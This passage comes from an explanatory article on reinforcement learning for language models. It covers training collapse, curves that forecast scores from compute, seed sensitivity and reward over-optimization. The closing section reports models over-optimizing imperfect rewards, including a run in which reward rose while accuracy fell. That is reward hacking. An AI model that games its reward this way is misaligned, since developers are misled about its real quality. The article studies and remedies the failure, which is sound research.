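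The researchers go further and present collapse as intrinsic to this kind of training. They prove that one strategy takes over with high probability, but only under particular assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers, and they expect occasional runs to avoid collapse. Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps without collapsing. The proof doesn't cover the CISPO loss used in that run, so the run doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that not every long run collapses.

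### Forecasting a run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which choices matter in long runs. They describe the average success rate $R$ after an amount of computing $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. With $B = 1$, using four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 80% of the possible gain.

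For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve of score against GPU-hours to the first 50,000 hours, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they predicted the score at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the larger model matched the smaller one with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

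The curves also show that the choice of loss and the numerical repair changed the ceiling on performance, while many popular tricks, including ways of normalizing advantages and ordering problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached it. A method that looks better in a short test may therefore end up worse, which would explain some of the contradictory advice in the field.

But these forecasts hold only for runs that stay stable, because the curve can rise or level off but cannot represent a collapse. Khatri and colleagues stopped their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some training choices became unstable beyond that, and they trained for longer only with the stable ones. They also measured success on problems from the same collection as the training problems.

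*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs end before the curve levels off, so a simpler formula often fits: the score rises with the logarithm of computing. Both formulas reliably forecast mathematics scores at up to twice the computing used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more because training on those tasks was noisier. Laboratories now do much of their reinforcement learning on such tasks, which are harder to forecast than mathematics.

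### Cured, avoided or paid for

In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert takes the view that "Stability of RL can be solved". He points to the many models trained this way and to open software that has made it easier than ever to start. He also writes that much of the recent work on algorithms has aimed to keep large mixture-of-experts models stable despite mismatches between sampling and training. Both statements can be true because the instability involved several problems, which have not all turned out the same way.

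Noisy learning is now mostly a matter of how much computation developers use. Starting from a pretrained model avoids the worst of the noise, and large batches average out the rest. Nobody found a way to get more information from a single score, so developers collect more scores. Each of Khatri and colleagues' training steps used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, which produced 768 scores from up to about 11 million tokens.

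Reinforcement learning is still sensitive to settings and seeds. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, two runs that differed only in their seed gave results of 84.4% and 59.6%. The long runs that closely matched their forecasts were single runs, so we can't tell from them how often a repeat would fail. A large company can test its settings on smaller runs and copy a recipe that has worked before. Someone with one or two processors has less room for error. Verma, who worked on that scale, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software and saw it collapse. Verma spent the next five versions stabilizing the training, and ended up with a stable run in which the model learned nothing.

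Collapse has become rarer early in training but remains a danger late in training. Developers can delay it with wider clipping limits, filtered problems and matching software, and they can watch the entropy and length of the model's outputs for early signs. If they save copies of the model during training, they lose only the computing done since the last good copy, instead of the whole model. This is an improvement on 2017, but these measures limit the damage from collapse more than they prevent it.

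### Over-optimization

Better algorithms and more careful engineering don't help with over-optimization, because it comes from flaws in the reward rather than failures in training. Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that people's preference for a model's summaries rises and then falls as optimization continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, measured the effect more precisely. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimized against the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality.

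With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in true quality followed simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. Larger reward models trained on more data allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty raised the measured reward at a given distance but not the true quality, so it helped no more than stopping early would have. A model judged the true quality, so the peak might be elsewhere if people judged it.

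Dropping reinforcement learning doesn't prevent over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO and related methods show the same rise and fall, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. Over-optimization comes from optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure of quality, regardless of the algorithm.

Verifiable rewards helped much more, because they changed how outputs were scored. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, where most developers train without a reward model. This is also one reason many of them could drop the KL penalty. But verifiable rewards protect only what the program checks. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy is to reward other good behavior, such as sensible use of tools, only when the answer is correct. Rewarding the answer alone was not a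 solution, since Verma's search agent collapsed with that reward but not with one that had several parts.

Programs still can't check answers in open-ended conversation. The 2022 formulas suggest either stopping before the peak or moving the peak further away. DeepSeek took the first approach by saving preference rewards for the end of R1's training, and Nvidia took the second with its larger reward model.
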